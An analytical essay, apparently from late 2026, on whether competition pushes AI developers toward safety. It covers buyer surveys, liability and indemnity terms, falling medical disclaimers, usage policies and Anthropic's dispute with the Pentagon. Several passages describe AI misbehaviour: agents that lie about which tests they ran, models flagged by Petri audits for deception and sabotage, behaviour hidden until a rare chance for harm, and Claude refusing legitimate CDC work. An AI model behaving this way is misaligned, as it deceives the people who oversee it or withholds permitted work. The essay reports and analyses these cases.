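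Other commercial surveys give a less clear ranking. When the analyst firm Futurum asked how companies choose AI vendors, 52 per cent named expertise, 51 per cent data handling and privacy, and 45 per cent price. YouGov found that the most common barriers to AI among small British businesses that use software were reliability and accuracy, at 65 per cent, and data security and privacy, at 51 per cent. But cost, skills and trust were the main obstacles in a survey of 1,320 micro and small businesses covered in SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*. The answers depend a good deal on which options a survey offers and whether it asks about AI in general or a particular supplier.

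Survey respondents can rank security above price without having to pay for it. A better test would offer buyers the same model with and without an extra safeguard, charge more for the safeguarded version, and raise the difference until they switched to the cheaper one. The surveys make it plausible that business buyers reward accuracy and data protection, but show little sign of demand for protection against catastrophe.

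Consumers seem to exert less pressure still. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 21 American users, 14 of whom had chosen a tool mainly because it was popular. Ten of those 14 took popularity as a sign of better security and privacy. The sample is tiny, but if many consumers reason like this, a developer with a large audience gets credit for safeguards whether or not it has them. One user said that no AI company was open enough about its protections to earn a preference.

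### Who saves money from a safeguard

Even a well-informed buyer has limited reasons to pay for safety. Suppose a developer could build two safeguards at $2 million each, one that prevents leaks of customers' data and another that stops criminals from using the model against people who have never dealt with the developer.

| | Leak safeguard | Misuse safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 million | $2 million |
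| Saving to customers | $3 million | $0.1 million |
| Saving to outsiders | $0 | $50 million |
| Net benefit to everyone | $1 million | $48.1 million |
| Most that customers would pay | $3 million | $0.1 million |

Customers would pay up to $3 million for the leak safeguard, so the developer could charge them $2.5 million and both sides would gain. They would pay at most $0.1 million for the misuse safeguard, and the developer would lose $1.9 million by building it. A developer that cares only about profit would build the leak safeguard and leave out the misuse safeguard, even though the misuse safeguard is worth 48 times as much to society as a whole.

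The market can fail to supply even the first one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The businesses bear the cost of such accidents. The developer decides how much to invest in safety before it negotiates its fees, so it can't threaten to withhold the investment unless the businesses cover its cost. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they split the benefit equally. In the example above, the developer would collect $1.5 million for a safeguard that cost it $2 million, so it would not build it.

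The customers could prevent this by promising the money in advance. But if there are 100 of them and each would save $30,000, none will pay $2 million alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. Customers may also do their own safety training, using data from their work. The accident rate may not rise then, but each business pays for work the developer could have done once for all of them.

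Competition among the customers has the opposite effect. A travel agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs and can take business from other agencies, so it gains more from safety than the agencies gain as a group. For five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that cutting one firm's accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to all five together. Each firm therefore invests more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Very thin profits can still reduce the firms' total spending on safety.

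Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and leaves harm to the public out of its main measure of welfare, so it can help explain only the left-hand column of the table. The right-hand column shows an externality, a limit on market incentives that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated sexual images made without the consent of the person shown. The harm falls on the victim, who has no contract to cancel. The same report adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, widespread or hard to trace.

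The law can turn an outsider's loss into a cost for the developer. In the example, the misuse safeguard becomes worth building once the developer expects to pay 3.8 per cent of the outsiders' $50 million in losses, which is the missing $1.9 million. Copyright indemnities work in a similar way. Developers promise to cover customers whom rights holders sue, and customers want that promise because the law lets these outsiders seek payment from them.

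Job candidates could matter more here than customers. A researcher who fears that a catastrophe could harm her and her family may refuse to work for a company that neglects the risk, even if no customer cares. The developer in the example should build the misuse safeguard if it would otherwise lose a researcher worth $1.9 million more than her replacement. Amodei's claim about recruits is therefore the more important part of his account, but it has the least independent evidence. The claim also depends on candidates having other good offers and knowing how each company behaves.

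### Has competition improved models' behaviour?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks competition is already helping with alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. He argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the pressure to release new models has given developers strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor created at Anthropic. It puts a model through realistic conversations meant to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour, and a second model scores the results. The scores of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved markedly over 2025.

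Rinehart does not explain how the market produced this result, but the most likely reason is that unreliable models lose customers. A software company can't let an agent work on its code unsupervised if the agent lies about which tests it ran, so honesty is partly a selling point. Developers can also react quickly when users complain. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised fixes, including some that same day.

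The Petri scores can't show that competition caused the improvement. They improved in the same year that developers gained a cheap way to measure and train against bad behaviour, and the tool might have had the same effect in a less competitive industry. Musk's xAI faced the same rivals, yet Rinehart himself calls it "a different story altogether". Its poor record didn't keep it out of the business market either. Its share of Ramp's customers grew in October 2026, although by then it was selling newer models than those Petri had scored in 2025.

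Training towards a score is also risky, because a developer may remove the behaviour that Petri detects and leave similar behaviour that it misses. Rinehart acknowledges that alignment is incomplete and that the trend may not hold as models become more capable. Buyers are likely to notice an agent that fails every week, but they are much less likely to spot one that behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to do serious harm, so they can't punish its developer beforehand.

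Critics of relying on a race to the top accept that it improves safety somewhat, but they object that making companies safer on average does not ensure that every company acts safely. For a chatbot's accuracy, the average is a reasonable guide, because a careless supplier mostly hurts its own customers, who can leave. For a danger such as an engineered pandemic, one careless developer may be enough, and the other eleven developers' caution would not protect anyone from its model. The 17 months that Meta took to publish a framework would matter little for chatbot accuracy but could matter greatly for pandemic risk.

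These critics want legal minimum standards alongside competition. Their position is close to that of Amodei, whose essay is mainly a proposal for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. He also announces voluntary steps by Anthropic, including a delay to its next training run. He would have less reason to propose a law if he thought customers and recruits could bring every developer up to an adequate standard.

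### Cheap models with no supplier to question

A 2026 congressional investigation provides some evidence that large buyers choose a cheaper model when it is good enough. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, examined three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report concluded that American businesses are increasingly adopting such models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

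An Airbnb assistant built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, as reported in Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

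Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The three cases can't establish that buyers put price first. The committees picked companies that were using Chinese models and called them illustrative, so the cases provide no evidence of how many buyers considered such a model and turned it down. The chairmen are also arguing for an American alternative and for restrictions on Chinese developers.

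Airbnb did not clearly give up its own safety, either. It runs Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, which can keep guests' messages away from the model's developer, and it has adapted the model to its own work. This arrangement may meet Airbnb's needs for privacy and accuracy as well as a contract with an American supplier would. The model could still have hidden weaknesses, and the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss them.

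The dangers to outsiders are more serious. The committees note that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An attacker who does this doesn't harm Airbnb, and Airbnb couldn't prevent it by choosing a different model for customer support. The misuse safeguard in the earlier example has the same problem, except that a developer of open-weight models can't add an effective one after release, because people already have copies.

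A company that downloads a model also skips most of the steps through which the insurer obtained its promises. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' finding that Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept a commercial agreement with one. Without a contract, a buyer has no retention terms to negotiate, no right to audit the developer and no renewal to refuse. It can test the model and question the company that hosts it, but neither gives the developer much reason to change how it trains the next model.

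American developers feel the effect through their prices. If a safeguard adds $1 million to a customer's bill and a free model without it performs nearly as well, the customer will choose the paid model only if the safeguard and the model's other advantages are worth more than the whole difference in cost. Two of the committees' twelve recommendations would change that calculation. One is an AI bill of materials, which would show buyers further down the supply chain which models a product contains. The other would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so those buyers could not choose them for their low price.

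## Disclaimers and liability terms

American AI developers don't promise in their standard business terms that a model's answers will be right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which sells the Copilot assistant, all disclaim accuracy in similar language. This similarity need not come from competition, because lawyers have their own reasons to reuse one another's text.

### Why standard terms become alike

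*Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) analyses two kinds of benefit that companies give each other by sharing a clause. Learning benefits come from past use, because somebody has already drafted the clause and courts may have ruled on what it means. Network benefits come from continued use by many companies, since each new ruling clarifies the clause for all of them and lawyers already know how to read it.

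Suppose ten developers could each save $20,000 by adopting a clearer liability clause. The first to use it would bear $50,000 in drafting costs and legal uncertainty, and each later user only $5,000. Together the ten would gain $105,000, but the first would lose $30,000, so all ten may keep the old clause. The old clause may also be the best one for most sellers, in which case copying it does them no harm.

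A clause may stay in use even after people know it is faulty. Gulati and Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* describes how lawyers often leave standard wording unchanged after a court has misinterpreted it. In another example, users noticed in 2026 that Microsoft's consumer terms described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". Similar wording appears in Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, which governed an earlier chatbot. According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, Microsoft agreed that the clause needed updating.

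If enough buyers compared contracts, they could force sellers to improve their terms, even if other buyers didn't read them. If a seller can't tell readers from non-readers, and the readers refuse to buy on bad terms, it may have to offer everybody the terms that readers want. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested this informed-minority argument by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. At that rate, a seller that drove away every reader would lose at most about 0.2 per cent of its potential customers, a small loss compared with the benefit of a clause that protects it from lawsuits.

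Competition among sellers does not seem to make up for this inattention. The legal scholar Friedrich Kessler argued that dominant companies use their position to impose one-sided terms, which implies that buyers should get fairer terms where competition is stronger. But Marotta-Wurgler (2008), in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, examined 647 software licences from many segments of the industry and found little evidence that competitive conditions affected their quality. She and Robert Taylor later studied changes in 264 consumer software licences between 2003 and 2010. They found that 39 per cent materially changed at least one term and that the average contract became longer and more favourable to the seller, according to Public Citizen's *Marotta-Wurgler & Taylor on Changes in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*.

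These studies concern ordinary software, most of it sold to people who click "I agree". Copying can explain why developers' terms are alike, and customers' inattention explains why the terms can stay poor. Inattention should matter much less in business contracts, because a corporation's lawyers will read a contract worth millions.

### What developers promise individuals and businesses

The table compares the standard terms for individuals from OpenAI, Anthropic (*Consumer Terms of Service*, 2025) and Microsoft (2025) with the business terms from OpenAI (services agreement, May 2025 version) and Anthropic (*Commercial Terms of Service*). Large customers may negotiate better terms.

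| | OpenAI, individuals | Anthropic, individuals | Microsoft Copilot, individuals | OpenAI, businesses | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of accuracy | None | None | None | None | None |
| Cap on the developer's liability | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | No figure in the Copilot terms | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments |
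| Who bears the risk of relying on output | User | User | User | Customer | Customer |
| Who pays if output infringes copyright | User | User | User | OpenAI, with exceptions | Anthropic, with exceptions |

Anthropic's terms give individuals less recourse than OpenAI's, although Anthropic presents itself as the careful company. After a year at $20 a month, a subscriber could recover at most $120 from Anthropic, half of OpenAI's limit. Anthropic also excludes liability for direct damages, whereas OpenAI excludes only indirect ones such as lost profits. Read literally, Anthropic's exclusion leaves a user nothing to claim, so the cap would matter only where the law overrides the exclusion. Anthropic and Microsoft also require individuals to cover the company's costs if their use of its chatbot leads to a claim against it. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. Direct competitors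 can keep such differences for years if hardly any subscribers read the terms.

All three companies also make users bear the risk of what agents do. OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 make users responsible for what agentic features do on their behalf, including purchases. Anthropic and Microsoft likewise hold the user responsible for a chatbot's actions. An agent with access to a bank account can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions, so users now carry a larger risk under much the same rule.

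Businesses get several promises that individuals do not. Anthropic promises not to train models on their data, and OpenAI promises to do so only if the customer explicitly agrees. Both may train on an individual's conversations unless that person opts out. OpenAI also warrants to businesses that its service will match its documentation, and it will share its outside security audits with them once a year on request. Buyers press suppliers on these points in security questionnaires, so customer pressure is a likely cause of the promises.

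Competitive pressure has not led developers to promise accurate output. OpenAI makes business customers solely responsible for evaluating output. Anthropic does much the same and also requires those customers to warn their own users that factual claims may be false. This requirement spreads Anthropic's wording to other companies. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that repeat the warning. Their sellers use this wording because they are Anthropic's customers, not because of competition.

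The liability caps look similar but have different exceptions. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, while the only exception Anthropic states is for indemnities against third parties' claims. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) already included the 12-month cap, the warranty about documentation and the refusal to promise accuracy, and all three remained about eighteen months later.

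A developer that guaranteed accuracy when its competitors did not might attract the customers with the most to lose from errors, and those customers would have less reason to check the answers. It would also struggle to estimate how much the guarantee would cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler point out that a firm that waives a warranty saves money in the short run but never learns what honouring it would have cost. When every developer disclaims accuracy, none collects the claims data it would need to price a guarantee.

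### How copyright indemnities spread

Developers offer customers much more protection against copyright claims, with indemnities that cover both legal defence and any damages. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had all introduced some such protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

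The offers came close together. Microsoft's conditions for covering users of GitHub, its platform for programmers, took effect on 1 November 2023. OpenAI's business terms of 14 November covered claims that its services, including the data used to train them, infringed someone's rights. Anthropic's indemnity for customers who connect their own software to Claude began on 1 January 2024, according to the announcement reproduced in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*.

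The promise to cover customers against copyright claims could be expensive because OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt it from their liability caps. Suppose a business pays a developer $50,000 a year and loses $2 million because a model gave it a wrong answer. It can normally recover at most $50,000, if anything. If the business instead owes $2 million to an author whose text the model reproduced, and no exclusion applies, the developer pays the whole amount.

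Rivals matched a costly term within months, as we would expect if competition raises commitments that customers value. Microsoft said it made one extension of its own cover because customers were worried about being sued. But the developers also shared a legal threat. A ruling against one customer could encourage suits against the developer itself, so each developer had its own reason to fight suits against its customers. Either competition or the legal threat could explain why the developers acted within months of each other.

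JD Supra notes that free users generally get no cover, although a ruling against one could set just as bad a precedent. This suggests that developers offered cover to attract paying customers rather than to avoid bad precedents, though rights holders also have less reason to sue someone with little money.

The current exclusions narrow the promise considerably. OpenAI will not pay if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored or switched off safety features, had no right to use its input, or faces a trademark claim over its commercial use of the output. OpenAI also excludes output from third parties' products, features still in testing and a tool that creates synthetic voices. Anthropic's list is similar but also excludes patented inventions that appear in output.

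Two indemnities that look the same in a comparison chart could leave a customer with very different bills because of small differences in wording. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity if the customer has modified the output, so an editor who changes a few words of an answer before publishing it could lose the protection altogether. Anthropic withdraws its indemnity only to the extent that the claim arises from the change.

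Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions that businesses building on its Azure OpenAI service must show they met if they want Microsoft to defend them against copyright claims. They must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test their product for copied material and keep the results. For open-ended writing and coding tools, they must also run filters that detect protected material and block jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The jailbreak filter can prevent misuse unrelated to copyright, so the indemnity gives customers a reason to keep a safeguard that also protects outsiders.

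Even attentive buyers may find this cover hard to track. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert found that Microsoft had deleted a paragraph about it from the terms for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, without mentioning the deletion in its description of the changes, although the cover continued.

Smaller sellers seem not to have matched the large developers' intellectual-property indemnities. State of AI, an unsigned online guide, reports that only 33 per cent of AI vendors offered such indemnities as standard, while 88 per cent capped their own liability. It attributes these March 2025 findings to the contract-rating firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre. If the second-hand figures are right, competition spread the indemnity among large developers but didn't make it standard across the industry.

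### The fall in medical disclaimers

Users are far more likely to see a disclaimer in a chatbot's answer than in its contract. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models from five developers included disclaimers in their answers about health. Between February and April 2025, they submitted 500 questions based on common internet searches. They also gave 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions to the models that could read images, and asked what each image meant. They submitted every item three times to each model.

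The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly stated that it was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count. Models released in 2022 included disclaimers in 26.3 per cent of their answers to the medical questions, compared with 12.4 per cent for models released in 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate also fell within each company's own range of models.

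| Developer | Earlier model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2022) | 0% (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024) | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| xAI | 6% (Grok Beta, 2023) | 0% (Grok 3) |
| Anthropic | 7.3% (Claude 3 Opus, 2024) | 1.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

Four rivals' disclaimer rates, which had differed widely, ended up close to zero and within about two percentage points of one another. If disclaimers protect users, the rivals converged on providing very little of that protection.

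The results for images are less clear. The paper gives an average disclaimer rate of 19.6 per cent for 2023 and 1.05 per cent for 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit its results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26.9 per cent of mammograms, 68.8 per cent of chest X-rays and 26 per cent of skin images. A simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10 per cent. Google's rate for chest X-rays had risen from 54.1 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

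Disclaimers were also less common on some of the topics where a mistake could do the most harm. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1 per cent of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4.8 per cent of those about emergencies and 2.5 per cent of those about drug safety and interactions. The models did better with images, and warned more often when the picture showed a high-risk condition.

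Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through APIs, so they would have missed any warning that a consumer app displays beside the conversation. They also tested every model in 2025. Their "2022" figure therefore describes how an old model behaved after any changes its developer had made since release.

Later studies found many more disclaimers, partly because some used broader definitions. In March 2026, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* reported that 99 per cent of answers contained a disclaimer or advice to seek care. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, published in June, found disclaimers in 96.9 per cent of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays of patients with cerebral palsy. Sharma and colleagues had found them in no more than 11.7 per cent of the same model's answers about mammograms. The definitions in these last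 two studies overlap a good deal, so the subject and phrasing of the questions probably matter too.

*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (August 2026) examined 300 answers about low back pain from American and Chinese models. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8 per cent of answers to written questions but only 28 per cent of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert included disclaimers in at least 84 per cent of their written answers but in none of their answers about images. The Chinese models included them in 32 per cent of answers about images, compared with 24 per cent for the American models, but each group gave only 25 such answers, so the difference is two answers.

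### Convenience, accuracy or a change of wording

Competition to make chatbots more convenient could explain the decline in disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues measured. Someone who asks ten questions about a rash does not want to be told each time that the model isn't a doctor, and a rival that leaves the disclaimer out will seem quicker and more confident. All four companies moved in the same direction, as this explanation predicts. But Sharma and colleagues caution that the companies do not disclose how they build such safety features, so outsiders can't tell which design changes caused the decline. Evidence that users had left a chatbot because of its warnings would make the explanation much stronger.

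Better accuracy is another possible explanation for the decline in disclaimers, since a model that is usually right has less need to warn people. Across the image tests, more accurate models did give fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). When each type of image was analysed separately, the relationship was statistically significant for mammograms but not for chest X-rays or skin images. The correlation is weak evidence that accuracy caused the decline, because newer models are both more accurate and less likely to give warnings, and it would appear even if developers had dropped the warnings for an unrelated reason. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate on mammograms fell from 11.7 per cent in its May 2024 version to 1.7 per cent in August and zero in November, which accuracy could explain only if it had improved very abruptly.

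The fall may also be partly a change of wording. A model that used to write "I am not a doctor" may now write "see a doctor today", which Sharma and colleagues would not count as a disclaimer but the March 2026 study would. For a patient with chest pain, the newer sentence is probably more useful. Such a change in wording would explain the high rates in some later studies, but not the flagship models that gave no disclaimer with images of back problems.

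It is also uncertain how much the old disclaimer protected users. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented cases to test whether disclaimers were more common where answers were more often potentially harmful. It found almost no relationship for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, so users could not have relied on the disclaimer to tell which answers to distrust. A general reminder might still lead some people to check with a doctor. A randomised trial could measure this by showing some users an answer with the disclaimer and others the same answer without it.

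A developer loses little legal protection by dropping medical warnings from its chatbot's answers, because the contract still contains a disclaimer. As of November 2026, OpenAI still told customers in its service terms that it did not intend its products for diagnosing or treating illness. A user harmed by bad medical advice would have to contend with that clause even if the chatbot had given no warning.

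## Usage policies and the Pentagon as a customer

A customer that dislikes a limit in a developer's usage policy can look for a supplier without that limit, so competition could easily weaken usage policies. Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a partial test of this. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, moved its work to rivals after Anthropic refused to drop two limits.

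### How a usage policy works

A developer lists the uses it forbids and makes the list binding by including it in its terms of service or a model's licence. Many developers also try to build the rules into the product. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Anthropic's methods. If a customer asks Claude to write malware, Claude will probably refuse because of how Anthropic trained it. If it doesn't, a separate safeguard may detect the exchange and intervene. The customer has also agreed not to write malware, so Anthropic can suspend the account.

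These safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to allow uses that suited the agency's mission. A public health agency may need answers that a developer wouldn't give to a stranger, and an exception for a vetted customer lets the developer keep its rules strict for everyone else.

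Anthropic gave the armed forces and intelligence agencies much wider exceptions. They use a separate family of models, Claude Gov, under a separate usage policy. By January 2026 that policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic has little ability to supervise these customers. The monitoring software in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The company also can't read the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model the Pentagon is already running. It had to trust the Pentagon to follow the remaining restrictions, which Judge Lin called "purely contractual".

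Usage limits also have to reach people who never deal with the developer. A school might buy a tutoring app whose maker gets Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The maker must follow both Anthropic's and Amazon's policies, and include suitable limits in its own terms for the school. Klyman (2024) pointed out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that Amazon offered models from seven developers with quite different policies. Amazon could have enforced each policy separately or applied the strictest rule in every category to every model, but Klyman found little evidence that resellers used the available tools to enforce developers' policies.

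Developers of open-weight models have even less control. It is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, the numbers that a user downloads, so a court might not enforce the licence. Klyman still expected most companies to comply rather than take the legal risk.

### What developers prohibited in 2024

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and sorted their prohibitions into 127 categories. All 30 banned illegal uses, but they agreed much less on what else to prohibit.

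| Prohibited content | Developers that banned it explicitly, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Invasion of privacy | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning or lobbying | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

All nine developers that banned political content were start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such ban. The Chinese developer DeepSeek broadly prohibited sexual content, while Meta and the French developer Mistral banned only content related to prostitution or sexual violence. Google prohibited monitoring people without their consent, and AI2, an American research institute, specifically prohibited military surveillance.

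Many developers also used these policies to protect their own business. Klyman found that 22 of the 30 developers forbade customers to train other models on their output or to build a competing service. About a third as many explicitly banned weapons, although the general ban on illegal uses would cover some weapons.

Klyman measured how alike two policies were by counting the categories on which both developers had made the same choice, either to ban a use or to leave it out. This method makes policies with few bans look similar, and some of the policies that looked most alike had very few. The two shortest lists banned 6 and 7 categories. Even if those lists had nothing in common, the two developers would agree on the other 114 categories, or 90 per cent. Anthropic banned 69 categories, so it could agree with the shortest list on at most 64, or 50 per cent.

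Klyman also suggested that competition could weaken usage policies. A business customer's cautious lawyers may recommend a model without restrictions, so a developer that wants as many business customers as possible has a reason to publish no policy. A developer can also keep a strict public policy and privately negotiate an exception for a customer it wants, such as a weapons manufacturer, in which case outsiders would see only the strict policy.

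### Looser terms for the military

The best-documented loosening of developers' usage policies concerns military use. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line from its policy that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make it easier to partner with armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to its AI office, the CDAO (2025).

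The news site The Intercept later sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's original contract did not allow "all lawful use", and that such explicit wording is unusual in defence contracts.

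Anthropic allowed this work through special terms, while its general policy still prohibits designing weapons and tracking people without their consent. Someone who compared only the developers' public policies would therefore miss the largest change in what Anthropic permits.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

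Amodei told the department in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, disagreed, and on 9 January 2026 he ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. He warned that he might instead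 use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later observed that this would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The following morning, Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

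### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics objected that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Amodei, who as the head of a competitor was not a neutral judge, dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo published by the news site The Information.

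On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026). The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, NVIDIA, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models. The announcement doesn't establish whether any of them kept limits in their contracts. By September the government had given The Intercept a copy of only one contract for classified work, OpenAI's.

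According to The Intercept (2026), a document showed that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected that wording, and the Pentagon said that no current contract contained it. But the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) points out that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, the company rejected at least one demand and still kept the department's business.

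### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's ban for all agencies, Hegseth's ban for military contractors, and the designation under a 2010 law | The designation under a 2018 law |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended all three | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
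| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

In the California case, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government offered only a four-page memo as justification and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin stressed that the department could still choose any AI vendor it liked.

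The appeals court gave national security more weight. In April its judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interfering in how the department obtained AI during a war, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September the majority found the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk.

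The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

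A victory might come too late for Anthropic to recover the work. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael said in September that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI use to other suppliers and would finish by the end of the month.

### Who should decide what is lawful

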